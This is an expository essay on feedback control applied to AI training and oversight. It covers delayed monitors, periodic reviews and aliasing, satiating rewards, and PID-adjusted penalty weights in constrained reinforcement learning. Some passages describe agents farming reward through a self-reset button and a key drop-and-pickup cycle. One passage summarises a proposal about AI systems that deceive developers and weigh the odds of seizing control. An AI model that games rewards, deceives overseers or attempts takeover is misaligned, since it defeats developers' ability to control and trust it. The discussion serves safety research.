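| Agent's time constant R, hours | kR | Overshoot with no delay | Delay at the stability limit, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 49% of the initial excess | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | none | 2.74 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | none | 3.14 |

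A faster-adapting agent helps in both respects. The frequency test gives the stability limit as kT = θ/sin θ, where θ is the phase margin of the undelayed loop in radians. This ratio lies between 1 and π/2. The loop therefore stays stable for any delay shorter than 1/k, which is two hours here, however slowly the agent adapts.

No gain can destabilise the undelayed loop, so its gain margin is infinite, but a long enough delay can still make it unstable. The course notes *Stability margins* describe another such loop, with an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of about 95 degrees. Turning up the gain of a prompt regulator in a test is therefore a poor way to find out how the loop will behave when readings arrive late.

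This result assumes that the agent adapts in a single stage. If it has two stages, for example because a learning algorithm must revise its estimates before its policy changes, their lags add up. In an example from the same notes, an integral controller followed by stages with time constants of 1 and 0.1 is stable only if the gain stays below 11. Van Beers and colleagues simulated a controller that tracked its target almost perfectly, then added a slow actuator to the system without changing the controller. The loop became unstable, although nothing in it had a fixed delay.

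A low gain can deal with such lags even when the designer doesn't know much about them. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Low-Gain Integral Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, studies integral control of systems that settle on their own when their inputs are constant. If such a system is linear, with one input and one output, a low enough gain always keeps it stable as long as the controller pushes in the right direction. The designer of such a monitor would need to know that stricter rules reduce violations in the long run, but not how quickly.

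The reason is a separation of timescales. If the strictness changes slowly enough, the agent has almost finished responding to one value before the next arrives, so the monitor measures nearly the full effect of its earlier changes. Power grid operators rely on this. They don't know exactly how the grid will respond, so they set a very low integral gain in the system that rebalances supply and demand.

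*Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much timescale separation is enough for controllers that steer a physical system towards its best operating point. It also finds that accelerated gradient descent, a faster method that works well in ordinary computation, isn't robust enough for such a loop. Proofs that penalty weights converge often similarly assume that the weight changes slowly compared with the policy.

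These results call for a slow regulator and a fast agent, where "fast" means that the agent adapts quickly to the regulator. This is compatible with the usual worry about oversight, which is that the agent does too much between corrections.

Timescale separation is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes the most general bounds as potentially very conservative. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove stability under a condition that doesn't depend on how fast the system responds. The one-stage monitor above, for example, needs no separation to be stable, though it needs some to avoid overshoot.

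### What a low gain costs

A slow regulator takes longer to correct errors. In the monitor example, the strictness has to rise from zero to D before the excess disappears, and it rises by k times the accumulated excess. If the loop settles, the net number of excess violations is therefore D/k, regardless of the agent's time constant. With an initial excess of 10 violations an hour, that is 20 violations at k = 0.5 per hour and 200 at k = 0.05. If each violation does serious harm, the stable but slow loop could be the worse choice.

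A low gain also leaves a larger excess when the problem keeps growing. Suppose the agent's violation rate would rise by one per hour every hour if strictness stayed fixed. The monitor then has to keep tightening the rules, and an integral controller tightens them only while there is an excess. The excess settles at 1/k, which is 2 violations an hour at the higher gain and 20 at the lower one.

When readings are late, a higher gain can make some disturbances worse, even if the regulator is stable. In the disk example with a one-hour delay, suppose other users fill and empty the disk in a regular cycle. At k = 0.5, the agent cuts a daily swing roughly in half, but it makes a swing that repeats every five or six hours almost 60% larger than it would be without correction. At k = 0.05, it never enlarges a swing by more than about 5%, but it does nothing useful about the daily one. A designer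 therefore needs to know which disturbances the system is likely to face.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

Many regulators check an agent only periodically. Suppose someone reviews the disk every S hours, reading it without delay, and the agent deletes at the rate set by each review until the next. During each interval it removes kS times the deviation found at the start. This is the earlier step-by-step loop with no delay and a gain per step of kS, so kS must be below 2 for stability and no more than 1 to avoid overshoot. At k = 0.5 per hour, reviews must be less than four hours apart for stability and at most two to avoid overshoot.

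Holding a correction fixed between reviews acts much like a delay. The information is fresh at each review and S hours old just before the next, so its average age is S/2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) gives an effective delay of about 3S/2 if the regulator waits until the end of the interval to apply its decision. In the disk example, this wait lowers the limit on kS from 2 to 1, the limit found earlier for feedback that lags by one action.

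The half-interval rule is reliable only when the level changes little between reviews. It would put the stability limit at kS = 3.14, while the actual limit is 2. It is more accurate when the decision waits a full interval, giving 1.05 when the actual limit is 1. MIT's course recommends sampling about 15 times as fast as the fastest variation the loop must follow, which reduces the phase margin by about 12 degrees. For k = 0.5 per hour, that means a review every 50 minutes.

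Infrequent reviews can still work if the designer chooses the correction to suit them. In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén simulate a controller that positions the arm of a disk drive. With a sampling interval of 0.3, in time units scaled to the arm's speed, it performs almost as well as one that measures continuously. With an interval of 1.4, the same controller is unstable, but one designed for that interval brings the arm to its target in two samples.

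The drones in van Beers and colleagues' tests had a similar problem with intermittent readings. One drone's controller ran 1,000 times a second, but its position readings arrived by Wi-Fi only 100 to 200 times a second, with occasional gaps. The controller kept using each reading until the next arrived, so its estimate of the drone's position could differ from the true position.

Reviews at intervals can also give a false picture of an oscillation, an effect engineers call aliasing. Wittenmark and colleagues show two waves, one at 0.1 cycles a second and the other at 0.9, that give identical readings when measured once a second.

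A fast oscillation can even disappear from the record. In the earlier example of a hard cutoff, the store swung between 50 and 150 every twenty minutes, passing through its set point of 100 at minutes 10, 20 and 30. A reviewer who checked at those times would find 100 units every time and conclude that the loop was working perfectly. If the reviewer checked every 21 minutes instead, each check would fall one minute later in the cycle. The record would then show a slow rise and fall over seven hours, and the reviewer might try to correct a drift that didn't exist.

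A reviewer needs more than two snapshots per cycle to follow a steady wave. Averaging the level between reviews removes much of a fast swing that might otherwise look like a slow one, but such filters add lag of their own, according to slides from the Technion, an Israeli university. A full log partly avoids this trade-off because a reviewer who reads every entry since the last review can see how large and how fast the swing was, though by then the agent has already acted.

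## Satiating rewards when the satiety signal arrives late

The agents in the earlier examples followed fixed rules, such as correcting a set fraction of the error in each reading. A satiating reward only determines which changes in the regulated level are rewarded and which are penalised, and training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour gets the most reward. Whether a late satiety signal leads to an overshoot therefore depends on what the agent knows about the delay and on which part of the reward is late.

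### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put an animal's drive, the distance between its internal state and its set points, into a formula. Each need, such as glucose or warmth, has a level h and a set point h*, and the drive D is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

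The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The numbers n and m control the shape of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and a strong need for one thing lowers the value of everything else.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance from the set point. The set point is 5, the level starts at 0, and each meal adds 1. The drive starts at 25 and the first meal lowers it to 16, which earns a reward of 9. The next four meals earn 7, 5, 3 and 1. A sixth meal would move the level past the set point and earn a reward of −1.

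Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Writing D₀ for the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, most of the terms in the discounted total combine, leaving

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. Maximising the reward is therefore the same as minimising the discounted distance from the set point, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main result.

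The result fails if γ = 1. The total reward is then the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever the route between them. An agent that eats eight meals loses 9 on the last three, but it gets all 9 back if it later discards three units. Discounting means that this detour lowers the total, but only slightly. At γ = 0.99, each step spent three units above the set point lowers it by about 0.09, and any decent reward from another source easily outweighs that. A designer who worries about harm during the overshoot would need to penalise the overshoot separately.

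### The same meals with a late reading

Now suppose the sensor reports the level three steps late, and the reward is the fall in the drive as measured by that sensor. The agent eats one meal per step while the reading is below 5.

| Meal | True level | Reward if the reading were current | Reading, three steps old | Reward actually received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
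| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | −5 | 5 | 1 |

The agent has had enough after the fifth meal, but the next three steps bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for earlier meals, so it keeps eating and stops only after the eighth. It then eats nothing for three steps while penalties of 1, 3 and 5 arrive. The overshoot is the eating rate multiplied by the delay, as it was for the hard cutoff.

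This agent is reactive because it uses the latest reading to decide on the next meal. A planner that accounts for the delay can do better with the same information by adding the meals from the last three steps to the reading. After five meals, the reading is 2 and three meals have yet to register, so the planner calculates that the true level is 5 and stops. The rewards of 5, 3 and 1 still arrive, but the planner doesn't treat them as a reason to continue.

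The delay doesn't change which number of meals is best. Every reward arrives three steps later, which multiplies the whole discounted sum by γ³ and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Five meals earn 25 before discounting and eight earn 16, whether the signal is prompt or late. So the reactive agent overshoots because it uses the signal badly, not because eating more earns a higher reward.

### What the planner needs

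The planner has to remember what the agent has recently eaten, because the delayed reading alone doesn't determine the true satiety level. When the reading is 2, the true level is 2 if the agent has been resting and 5 if it has been eating steadily.

Training can hide this problem. An agent without memory might learn by trial and error to stop eating at a reading of 2, which brings it to exactly the right level if it always starts at 0 and eats one unit per step. A faster version of the agent that eats two units per step would reach 8 with the same habit. If the level has been at 2 for a while, the agent doesn't eat at all, although it is three units short.

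The planner also needs a correct model of the delay and of what each meal does. If the delay is five steps but the planner counts only the last three meals, it stops at 7, because the other two meals are in neither the reading nor its count. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) adds a complication found in real bodies, which is that the level falls even when the agent does nothing. The planner must then also subtract what its body uses up during the delay. This may be easier than it sounds, since an agent can know its own needs much better than its surroundings. Yoshida and colleagues point out that we can all predict when we will be hungry, even if we don't know where the food will be.

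Finally, the planner has to give enough weight to later penalties. This didn't matter in the example because the whole reward was late. It matters a lot if the base reward is immediate and only the satiety part is late, which is a natural way for Millidge's proposal to fail. The rewards of 9, 7, 5 and so on can be split so that each meal earns 10 at once and brings a later satiety penalty, which is 1 for the first meal, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. With no discounting, the agent still does best with five meals.

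With discounting, a planner eats the next meal whenever 10 is more than the charge multiplied by γ raised to the power of the delay. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of three steps, it still eats five meals. At γ = 0.9, it eats seven with the same delay and fourteen with a delay of ten steps. The planner has a perfect memory and a perfect model, and it overshoots because doing so earns it more discounted reward.

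Ending an episode early has a similar effect. If a training run stops before the penalties for the last three meals arrive, those meals keep their full reward, and an agent trained on runs of fixed length can learn to binge at the end of each one.

### When an old reading sets the price

A designer who doesn't want the agent to wait for its reward could calculate it at the moment of eating, as the drive at the current reading minus the drive at one meal above that reading. This reward is wrong whenever the reading is old. With a three-step delay, the first four meals earn 9 each because the reading is still 0, and the next four earn 7, 5, 3 and 1. Eight meals therefore earn 52 in total, compared with 43 for five.

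Planning doesn't help, since a planner would also choose eight. The problem gets worse if the agent can also discard food and the designer sets the reward for discarding in the same way. The agent can then eat while the reading is low and discard while it is high, so the store swings between 2 and 8 for ever and the agent earns reward on every step except when the reading is exactly 5. With a prompt reading, the rewards over any such round trip would sum to zero before discounting, but with the old reading the limit cycle yields unlimited reward, and a better planner will find it more reliably.

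When the sensor is slow, giving the correct reward late is therefore safer than guessing it early from an old level. A prompt reward can also work, but only if the level used to calculate it includes what the agent has taken in but the sensor hasn't yet registered.

The closest experiments don't show whether training tends to produce something like the reactive agent or something like the planner. Laurencon and colleagues' simulated agent learns how its body responds to its actions, but it senses its distance from the set point without delay. Metoyer's agents also saw their current needs.

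Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 simulated learners that started 30 units from the set point with no information about which actions were good. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed further than 61 units. The learners turned back because each step in the wrong direction brought an immediate penalty, so the result may not hold when the signal arrives late. A direct test would delay the agent's reading of its need by a fixed number of steps and compare agents that can observe their recent intake with agents that can't.

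### How animals stop in time

Animals have the same problem because digestion takes longer than eating. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste solves part of it. In their model, the brain uses the taste and smell of food to estimate how the food will eventually affect the animal's needs, and calculates the reward from that estimate without waiting for digestion.

This explains some otherwise odd results. Food delivered straight into a vein isn't rewarding, though it reduces the need as well as eaten food does. Saccharin is rewarding, though it contains no calories. In an experiment from 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach.

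Taste lets the reward arrive promptly, but it doesn't indicate how much the animal has already consumed. If the brain judged need from the blood, it would value every mouthful as if it were the first, which is the mistake in the eight-meal example. Keramati and Gutkin's model avoids this by assuming that need updates as soon as the animal eats or drinks.

Real thirst seems to avoid it with an early estimate. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded a group of neurons that drive drinking in mice. A night without water made these neurons very active. When the mice could drink again, the activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to normal. Five minutes after the water became available, the concentration of their blood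 still hadn't changed. The neurons therefore respond to something much like the planner's sum: the blood's current concentration, adjusted for water that hasn't reached it yet.

Other experiments in the same study make this interpretation more convincing:

- Neither the sight of water nor licking at an empty bottle quietened the neurons, so the signal depends on actually taking in liquid.
- Salty water, which makes dehydration worse, quietened them at first, but the effect reversed after about a minute. Some later signal, perhaps from the throat or stomach, corrects a bad estimate long before the blood does.
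- Cold, dry metal in the mouth was enough to quieten them. The early estimate is a guess from indirect evidence, and it can be wrong.
- When the researchers switched the neurons off with light, thirsty mice stopped drinking. They started again about two minutes after the light went off.

These recordings don't entirely fit Keramati and Gutkin's account, in which satiety depends only on the water that enters the body and not on how it feels in the mouth. The effect of the cold metal suggests that the mouth affects thirst itself as well as the reward for drinking.

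The evidence on hunger is harder to interpret. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded the activity of neurons that drive eating, using mice that had gone a night without food. The neurons became less active as soon as a food pellet appeared, and on average 96% of the drop came before the first bite. Peanut butter had a stronger effect than ordinary food, and it reduced the neurons' activity even when it was inside a container that the mice couldn't open.

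This change certainly anticipates eating, but it can't be a count of food eaten, because the mice hadn't eaten any and then went on to eat. Chen and colleagues think it is a signal to stop searching for food. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* offers the same explanation, but also suggests that the fast response gives the brain feedback before the slower satiety hormones do. Only this early feedback would help with overshoot.

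If anticipation prevents overshoot, animals with faulty anticipation should eat or drink too much. Mark Andermann, who studies these circuits, makes this prediction in Technology Networks' *Neurons anticipate body's response to food and water*. It is only a prediction, but testing it would be a good way to check the idea.

Millidge's remark that people don't drink harmful amounts of water is mostly right. Water intoxication, in which too much water dilutes the sodium in the blood, occasionally kills people. But many of the known victims were drinking for a reason other than thirst, such as a contest or a fixed drinking plan during a long race. These cases show that satiety can't limit behaviour driven by something else, rather than that thirst stops too late.

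The kidneys provide a second safeguard because they can excrete extra water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two brain circuits that adjust the hormone controlling this excretion before any change in the blood is detectable.

Overeating may also have a cause other than delay. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, regardless of need. If each meal in the example earned an extra 4, the sixth and seventh would be worth eating even if the satiety signal arrived immediately. An agent that goes past its set point may therefore have a late signal, a second source of reward, or both, and a faster sensor fixes only the late signal.

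### The case for satiation

Millidge argues that bounded goals give an agent less reason to go to extremes. Metoyer credits the same argument to Pihlakas and Pyykkö, who in 2025 also proposed a set of small test environments for such goals.

One objection to bounded goals is that they don't limit how much effort an agent puts into making sure it has met them. An agent that should keep exactly 100 spare parts in stock could still build ever stronger defences around them, or create a helper without the same restraint. Supporters answer that the agent should also get diminishing returns from things like defences, and that it should remain responsible for what its helpers do. They regard bounded goals as one requirement among several, which seems right. The case for bounded goals also depends on the agent finding out in time that it has reached its target.

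Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses satiation differently. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, worries that training may give an AI system an unintended desire, such as wanting high scores, and that the system may deceive its developers to satisfy it. If satisfying the desire takes few resources, developers could do so themselves, for example by giving the system full marks on every task unless they catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would give it a reason to keep trying.

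To set the payment, the proposal has developers look for a guaranteed amount that the system values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If all its unintended desires are cheap, the system should try to seize control only if it puts its chance of success above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. A system sure of payment would need to be 99% confident of success, but one that is only 60% sure would need about 59%. Delay could matter because a system that has to wait for its payment may have less reason to trust that it will come. Late detection is also a problem because developers may pay for a task before they discover what happened during it.

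Redwood is open about the weaknesses:

- Satiation won't hold a system that is vastly more powerful than its developers.
- A satisfied system may not try as hard, and training it to try harder may make it harder to satisfy.
- If a system also has more ambitious harmful goals, satisfying its cheap desires leaves those goals in charge.
- Developers need to know what the system wants. When Redwood's author tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

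The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives, and a learning system doesn't always do what its incentives favour.

### A capped reward that didn't work

This is clear in Metoyer's experiment, where agents almost never learned the grid-world task once they could reset their own needs. The cap on their satiety reward follows from the same formula as before. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, so the initial drive D₀ was 0.75. The formula only subtracts from D₀, so the agents could not earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs, however often they pressed the reset.

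Reaching the goal earned up to 1 more. On the layouts that Metoyer checked, the best routes to the goal had a discounted return of at least 1.46. These routes included one or two uses of the reset before finishing the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7, less than half of that, and nearly all of it came from keeping their needs low.

These agents chose their actions almost at random, and mostly did not press the reset over and over. In one setting they pressed it on only 6% of steps, less than half as often as an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task.

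He suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards from pressing the reset may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, which should keep its needs low and earn most of the cap without any skill.

Charging the agent for each press restored the task only when the charge was large enough. In groups of 20 runs, one agent learned the task with no charge, three did at a charge of 0.01, and all 20 did at 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that only about three would learn it at 0.1, and the size of the improvement surprised him. With no satiety reward at all, 11 of 20 agents learned the task, more than when agents could fill the satiety signal themselves at no charge or at a charge of 0.01.

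The problem also appeared in a second task, where no agent out of 20 succeeded with the reset and all 20 did without it. Both tasks were small, and Metoyer used only one learning algorithm, so other learners may cope better. But the result shows that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee stable or intended behaviour. The bound limits what an agent can gain by misbehaving, but doesn't determine whether training will find better behaviour. The bound also requires the drive at the end of one step to be the drive at the start of the next. If the reward is calculated from an old reading, that is no longer true, and the reward is no longer bounded.

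Some of Metoyer's agents without the reset went wrong in another way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp something. None of 20 agents did this when the needs grew back slowly, but 18 of 20 did when they grew back about five times as fast. At a still faster rate, the agents that did this lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode on the satiety reward because their other needs stayed unmet.

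The needs were always up to date, even though from outside this cycling looks much like a delayed loop that can't settle. The cycling disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step in the learning algorithm that rescales its training signal, but without that step, agents with only the task reward never learned the task. A designer who sees an agent cycle around a satiating reward should therefore check the learning algorithm as well as the delay.

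## Penalty weights that adjust during training

In a small task such as Metoyer's grid world, a designer can find the right penalty weight for an unwanted action by trying several. In a larger task, nobody knows beforehand which weight will keep the unwanted action within bounds, so many developers use a rule that adjusts the weight during training.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the usual framework for this. The designer specifies a reward, a cost and a limit d, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the most expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. For the delivery robot from the first section, d is one collision per hundred trips. Training then maximises

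reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 the robot learns as if collisions were free, and a very large λ teaches it to stay in the depot.

### Why the standard update is integral control

After each batch of trips, the standard rule changes the weight to

max(0, λ + K × (cost − d))

where K is the weight's learning rate. Suppose K is 0.5, the weight starts at zero, and successive batches have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 collisions per hundred trips. The weight rises to 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, then stays at 5. Apart from the floor at zero, it is always K times the sum of all past excesses, which makes the rule integral control.

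A penalty that depends only on the current excess disappears when the excess does, so it needs some lasting excess to keep working, much as Meadows's room settles a little below the thermostat's setting. Platt and Barr made this point in *Constrained Differential Optimization* about the quadratic penalties then popular for neural networks, which don't guarantee that the system meets its constraint when other forces act on it. An accumulated weight avoids this problem because it can stay at whatever value holds the excess at zero.

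The example also shows the drawback. The weight is highest when the collision rate has just fallen to its limit. If a weight of 3 would be enough to hold the rate there, the penalty is now too large, and the robot will become more cautious than it needs to be. The weight starts to fall only once the rate is below the limit.

### Two accumulators in one loop

The policy is an accumulator too, because each round of training adds a small change to what the policy already does. Let x be the cost minus its limit. In the simplest version of Platt and Barr's analysis, the reward pushes the cost up, the weight pushes it down, and the weight adds up the excess:

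x′ = p − A x − λ

λ′ = a x

Here p is the push from the reward at the limit, A is how fast that push weakens as the cost rises, and a is the gain of the weight. (The weight is in units that make one unit push the cost down by one per round.) Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + A x′ + a x = 0

This also describes a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. If A is zero, the cost oscillates forever, even though every reading is up to date. An accumulator's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, so two of them together produce a lag of half a cycle, which turns a correction into a reinforcement. The disk in the earlier example had only one accumulator, so the other quarter cycle had to come from a delay.

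If A is positive, the swings die away. In the general case, A is the curvature of the original objective plus the weight times the curvature of the cost. Platt and Barr proved that the system converges to a solution if A is always positive. But the designer doesn't choose A, which depends on the task and changes as the policy and the weight change. Nothing guarantees that A is positive for a large neural network.

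Now suppose the weight responds to a reading that is T rounds old, so that λ′ = a x(t − T). For a short delay, x(t − T) is roughly x − T x′, and the equation becomes

x″ + (A − aT) x′ + a x = 0

The delay T reduces the friction by aT, so no friction is left when T reaches about A/a, and the swings grow for longer delays. A delay between a change in the weight and the policy's response has the same effect.

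This is the same equation as for the slow monitor with a gradually adapting agent, with 1/A as the agent's time constant and a/A as the monitor's gain, so the earlier results also apply here. The table compares the estimate A/a with the exact limit for A = 0.1 per round.

| Gain a | Overshoot with no delay | Estimated delay limit A/a, rounds | Exact limit, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | none | 40 | 54.9 |
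| 0.01 | 16% of the initial excess | 10 | 11.5 |
| 0.04 | 44% | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Delay destabilizes loops with little friction much more easily. With A = 0.02 and a = 0.01, one swing takes about 63 rounds, and a delay of just over two rounds is enough to make the swings grow. A developer looking at a plot of these swings might not suspect a delay that is only 3% of the cycle.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

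*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied this analysis to deep reinforcement learning and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where a robot moves around an arena to reach goals or press buttons. The robots range from a simple moving point to a four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so pursuing more reward tends to increase the cost.

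With the standard update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. In one Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, the weight trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training. The same lag occurs in the collision example, where the weight keeps rising until the cost falls back to its limit.

Their remedy is a PID controller, the most common kind in industry, named after its three terms:

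λ = max(0, P × excess + I × accumulated excess + D × recent rise in cost)

**The proportional term** responds to the current excess. In the spring equation it adds P to the friction, giving about A + P − aT when the delay is short. If P is more than aT, this makes up for the friction that the delay removes. But P has an upper limit, because a loop that relies mainly on this term is the basic delayed loop with gain P, which becomes unstable when PT exceeds π/2.

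**The integral term** is the standard update. It has to stay, because it is the only one that removes a lasting excess.

**The derivative term** responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches its limit. Stooke and colleagues apply it only when the cost is rising, so it never slows a fall. If the reward pushes the cost up at a constant rate p and there is no friction, the first overshoot is p/√a without this term and p/√(a(1 + D)) with it. Setting D = 3 would halve the overshoot. However, the term weakens the friction from the other sources, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

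The proportional term produced most of the improvement in their experiments. Setting P = 1 damped the oscillations in the Doggo button task at all four cost limits, from 50 to 200. In a harder Doggo task, it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for all but the lowest integral gains. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, the proportional term lowered the total violation during training for every integral gain below 0.1. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task and slowed the cost's approach to its limit, which gives anyone watching more time to intervene.

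These controllers worked with a somewhat outdated measurement. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, but each simulated robot took only 128 steps between policy updates. The total cost of a finished episode therefore reflected about eight policies, and the average step was about four updates old. Stooke and colleagues did not vary this lag, so their results show that the extra terms help at one level of delay, but not how much delay they can offset.

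They also found that the gain depends on the units of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect, so the controller behaves as if its settings were ten times smaller. When they rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's, training was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

### When a higher gain calms the cost

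As they raised the integral gain without adding a proportional term, the cost oscillations became smaller and faster, and eventually disappeared. This seems to conflict with everything said so far about delay, because a delayed loop should become less stable as its gain rises.

The spring equation explains the first part. At low gains the oscillation came mainly from the two accumulators, and without a delay its size and period both shrink in proportion to 1/√a. A hundredfold increase in gain should therefore reduce the swings in cost to a tenth of their size and a tenth of their period. The delay limit A/a also falls a hundredfold, but this matters only once the limit is shorter than the actual delay.

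The oscillation in the weight doesn't shrink in the same way. In the frictionless version, the weight swings between zero and 2p whatever the gain. A high gain also magnifies noise, because an error in one batch's cost estimate moves the weight a hundred times further at a gain of 0.1 than at 0.001. When Stooke and colleagues compared these two gains, the higher one kept the cost close to its limit, but the weight swung between its extremes and the robot earned less reward.

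The loss of reward comes from how the objective is scaled during training. The whole objective is divided by 1 + λ to keep updates from becoming too large, so the reward's share of each update is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 the update depends only on reward, and at λ = 99 reward's share is 1%. When λ jumps between extremes, the robot learns about speed in some rounds and about safety in others. The proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the robot could learn about both in every round.

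A weight that jumps like this acts much like the hard cutoff described earlier, whose swings are small when the level changes slowly and the delay is short. Both conditions hold here. Stooke and colleagues used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update, so the cost couldn't change much before the weight switched again. Their plots of the whole run are also smoothed, which would hide a fast swing. The result is therefore compatible with the delay limits but doesn't confirm them, because noise alone could also have made the weight jump.

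The same all-or-nothing behaviour appears if a developer calculates the ideal weight directly. For a fixed policy, the standard objective is linear in λ, so the ideal weight is the highest permitted value if the cost is over its limit and zero if it is under. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the objective so that its best weight can lie between these extremes, then searching for that weight.

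### Estimating what pushes the cost

Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) use active disturbance rejection control. Unlike a PID controller, this method estimates how factors other than the penalty weight are changing the cost, then adjusts the weight to cancel their combined effect, f. These factors include the robot's growing skill at earning reward and the noise in each batch.

The method has two parts, an observer and a controller. The observer is a small calculation that runs alongside training. It uses the current weight and its estimate of f to predict how the cost's rate of change will develop, then corrects the estimate based on how the cost's actual behavior differs from the prediction. The observer's gain ω sets the speed of this correction, and the estimate lags a slow change in f by about 1/ω. The controller adds the estimate to the weight, so that the penalty offsets the push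 without an excess having to build up first.

The second part is a limit that tightens gradually, starting at the robot's current cost and smoothly approaching the final limit. An untrained robot's cost may start far above the final limit, and imposing that limit immediately makes the penalty weight rise sharply. If the cost is initially steady at 65, the final limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per round, the moving limit is about 54 after ten rounds, 41 after twenty and 29 after forty.

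Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough observer gain, the observer estimates f with less error than integral control does at every frequency. If the gain also meets a second condition, the observer's estimate has less phase lag, so corrections should arrive earlier. The theorem applies to a simplified continuous-time loop with no delay in its readings. In that loop a faster observer is always better, which can't be true once readings are delayed.

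When Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer into their control rule, the result is a PID controller around the moving limit, and a larger observer gain ω raises all three of its gains. With their default settings, an observer gain of 1 would give proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01, compared with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 in the PID baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from higher gains rather than from the observer. Comparing the two methods at matched gains would settle this.

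The largest reported reductions compared with PID are 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. All three come from one setting in one task, in which a simulated racing car drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. The standard update did slightly worse than PID in that setting.

| Racing-car task, trained with PPO | Episodes over the limit | Average size of violation | Average cost (limit 25) |
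|---|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 84% | 30.2 | 53.4 |
| PID | 79% | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| New method, main gain 1 | 70% | 18.6 | 39.9 |
| New method, main gain 0.1 (default) | 33% | 5.8 | 21.2 |
| New method, main gain 0.01 | 20% | 2.5 | 15.4 |

The average improvement over five runs was smaller. In the same task, with the default gain, the violation rate fell by about a third, from 72% under PID to 47%, and results varied a lot between runs. Both baselines used default values from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, in every task. Tuning them for each task would probably have narrowed the gap.

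Both parts of the method seem to matter. In the racing-car task, the violation rate was 33% with the full method, 65% without the moving limit, and 54% without the observer-gain component. The moving limit led to fewer violations overall, even though it tolerates violations early on and Zhang and colleagues counted violations against the final limit.

In a button-pressing task with the racing car, however, two of the four learning algorithms tested violated the limit more often with the new method than with the standard update. Lower cost also sometimes came with lower reward. In a hopping task, one algorithm's violation rate fell from 39% to 1%, but its reward fell by a quarter. Its average cost was 12, less than half the limit, so the controller was holding cost well below its set point.

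### Several limits at once

PID controllers still need tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms reduce oscillation but give developers more settings to choose. With several limits, the control loops also affect each other, because every weight acts through the same policy. A robot that slows down to avoid walls may spend longer near other hazards, which raises a second weight. When *LOCU* (2026) tested PID weights on a task with multiple constraints, only a narrow range of settings, including an integral gain of 0.001, tracked the limits fairly steadily. The method had been much less sensitive to its settings with a single limit.

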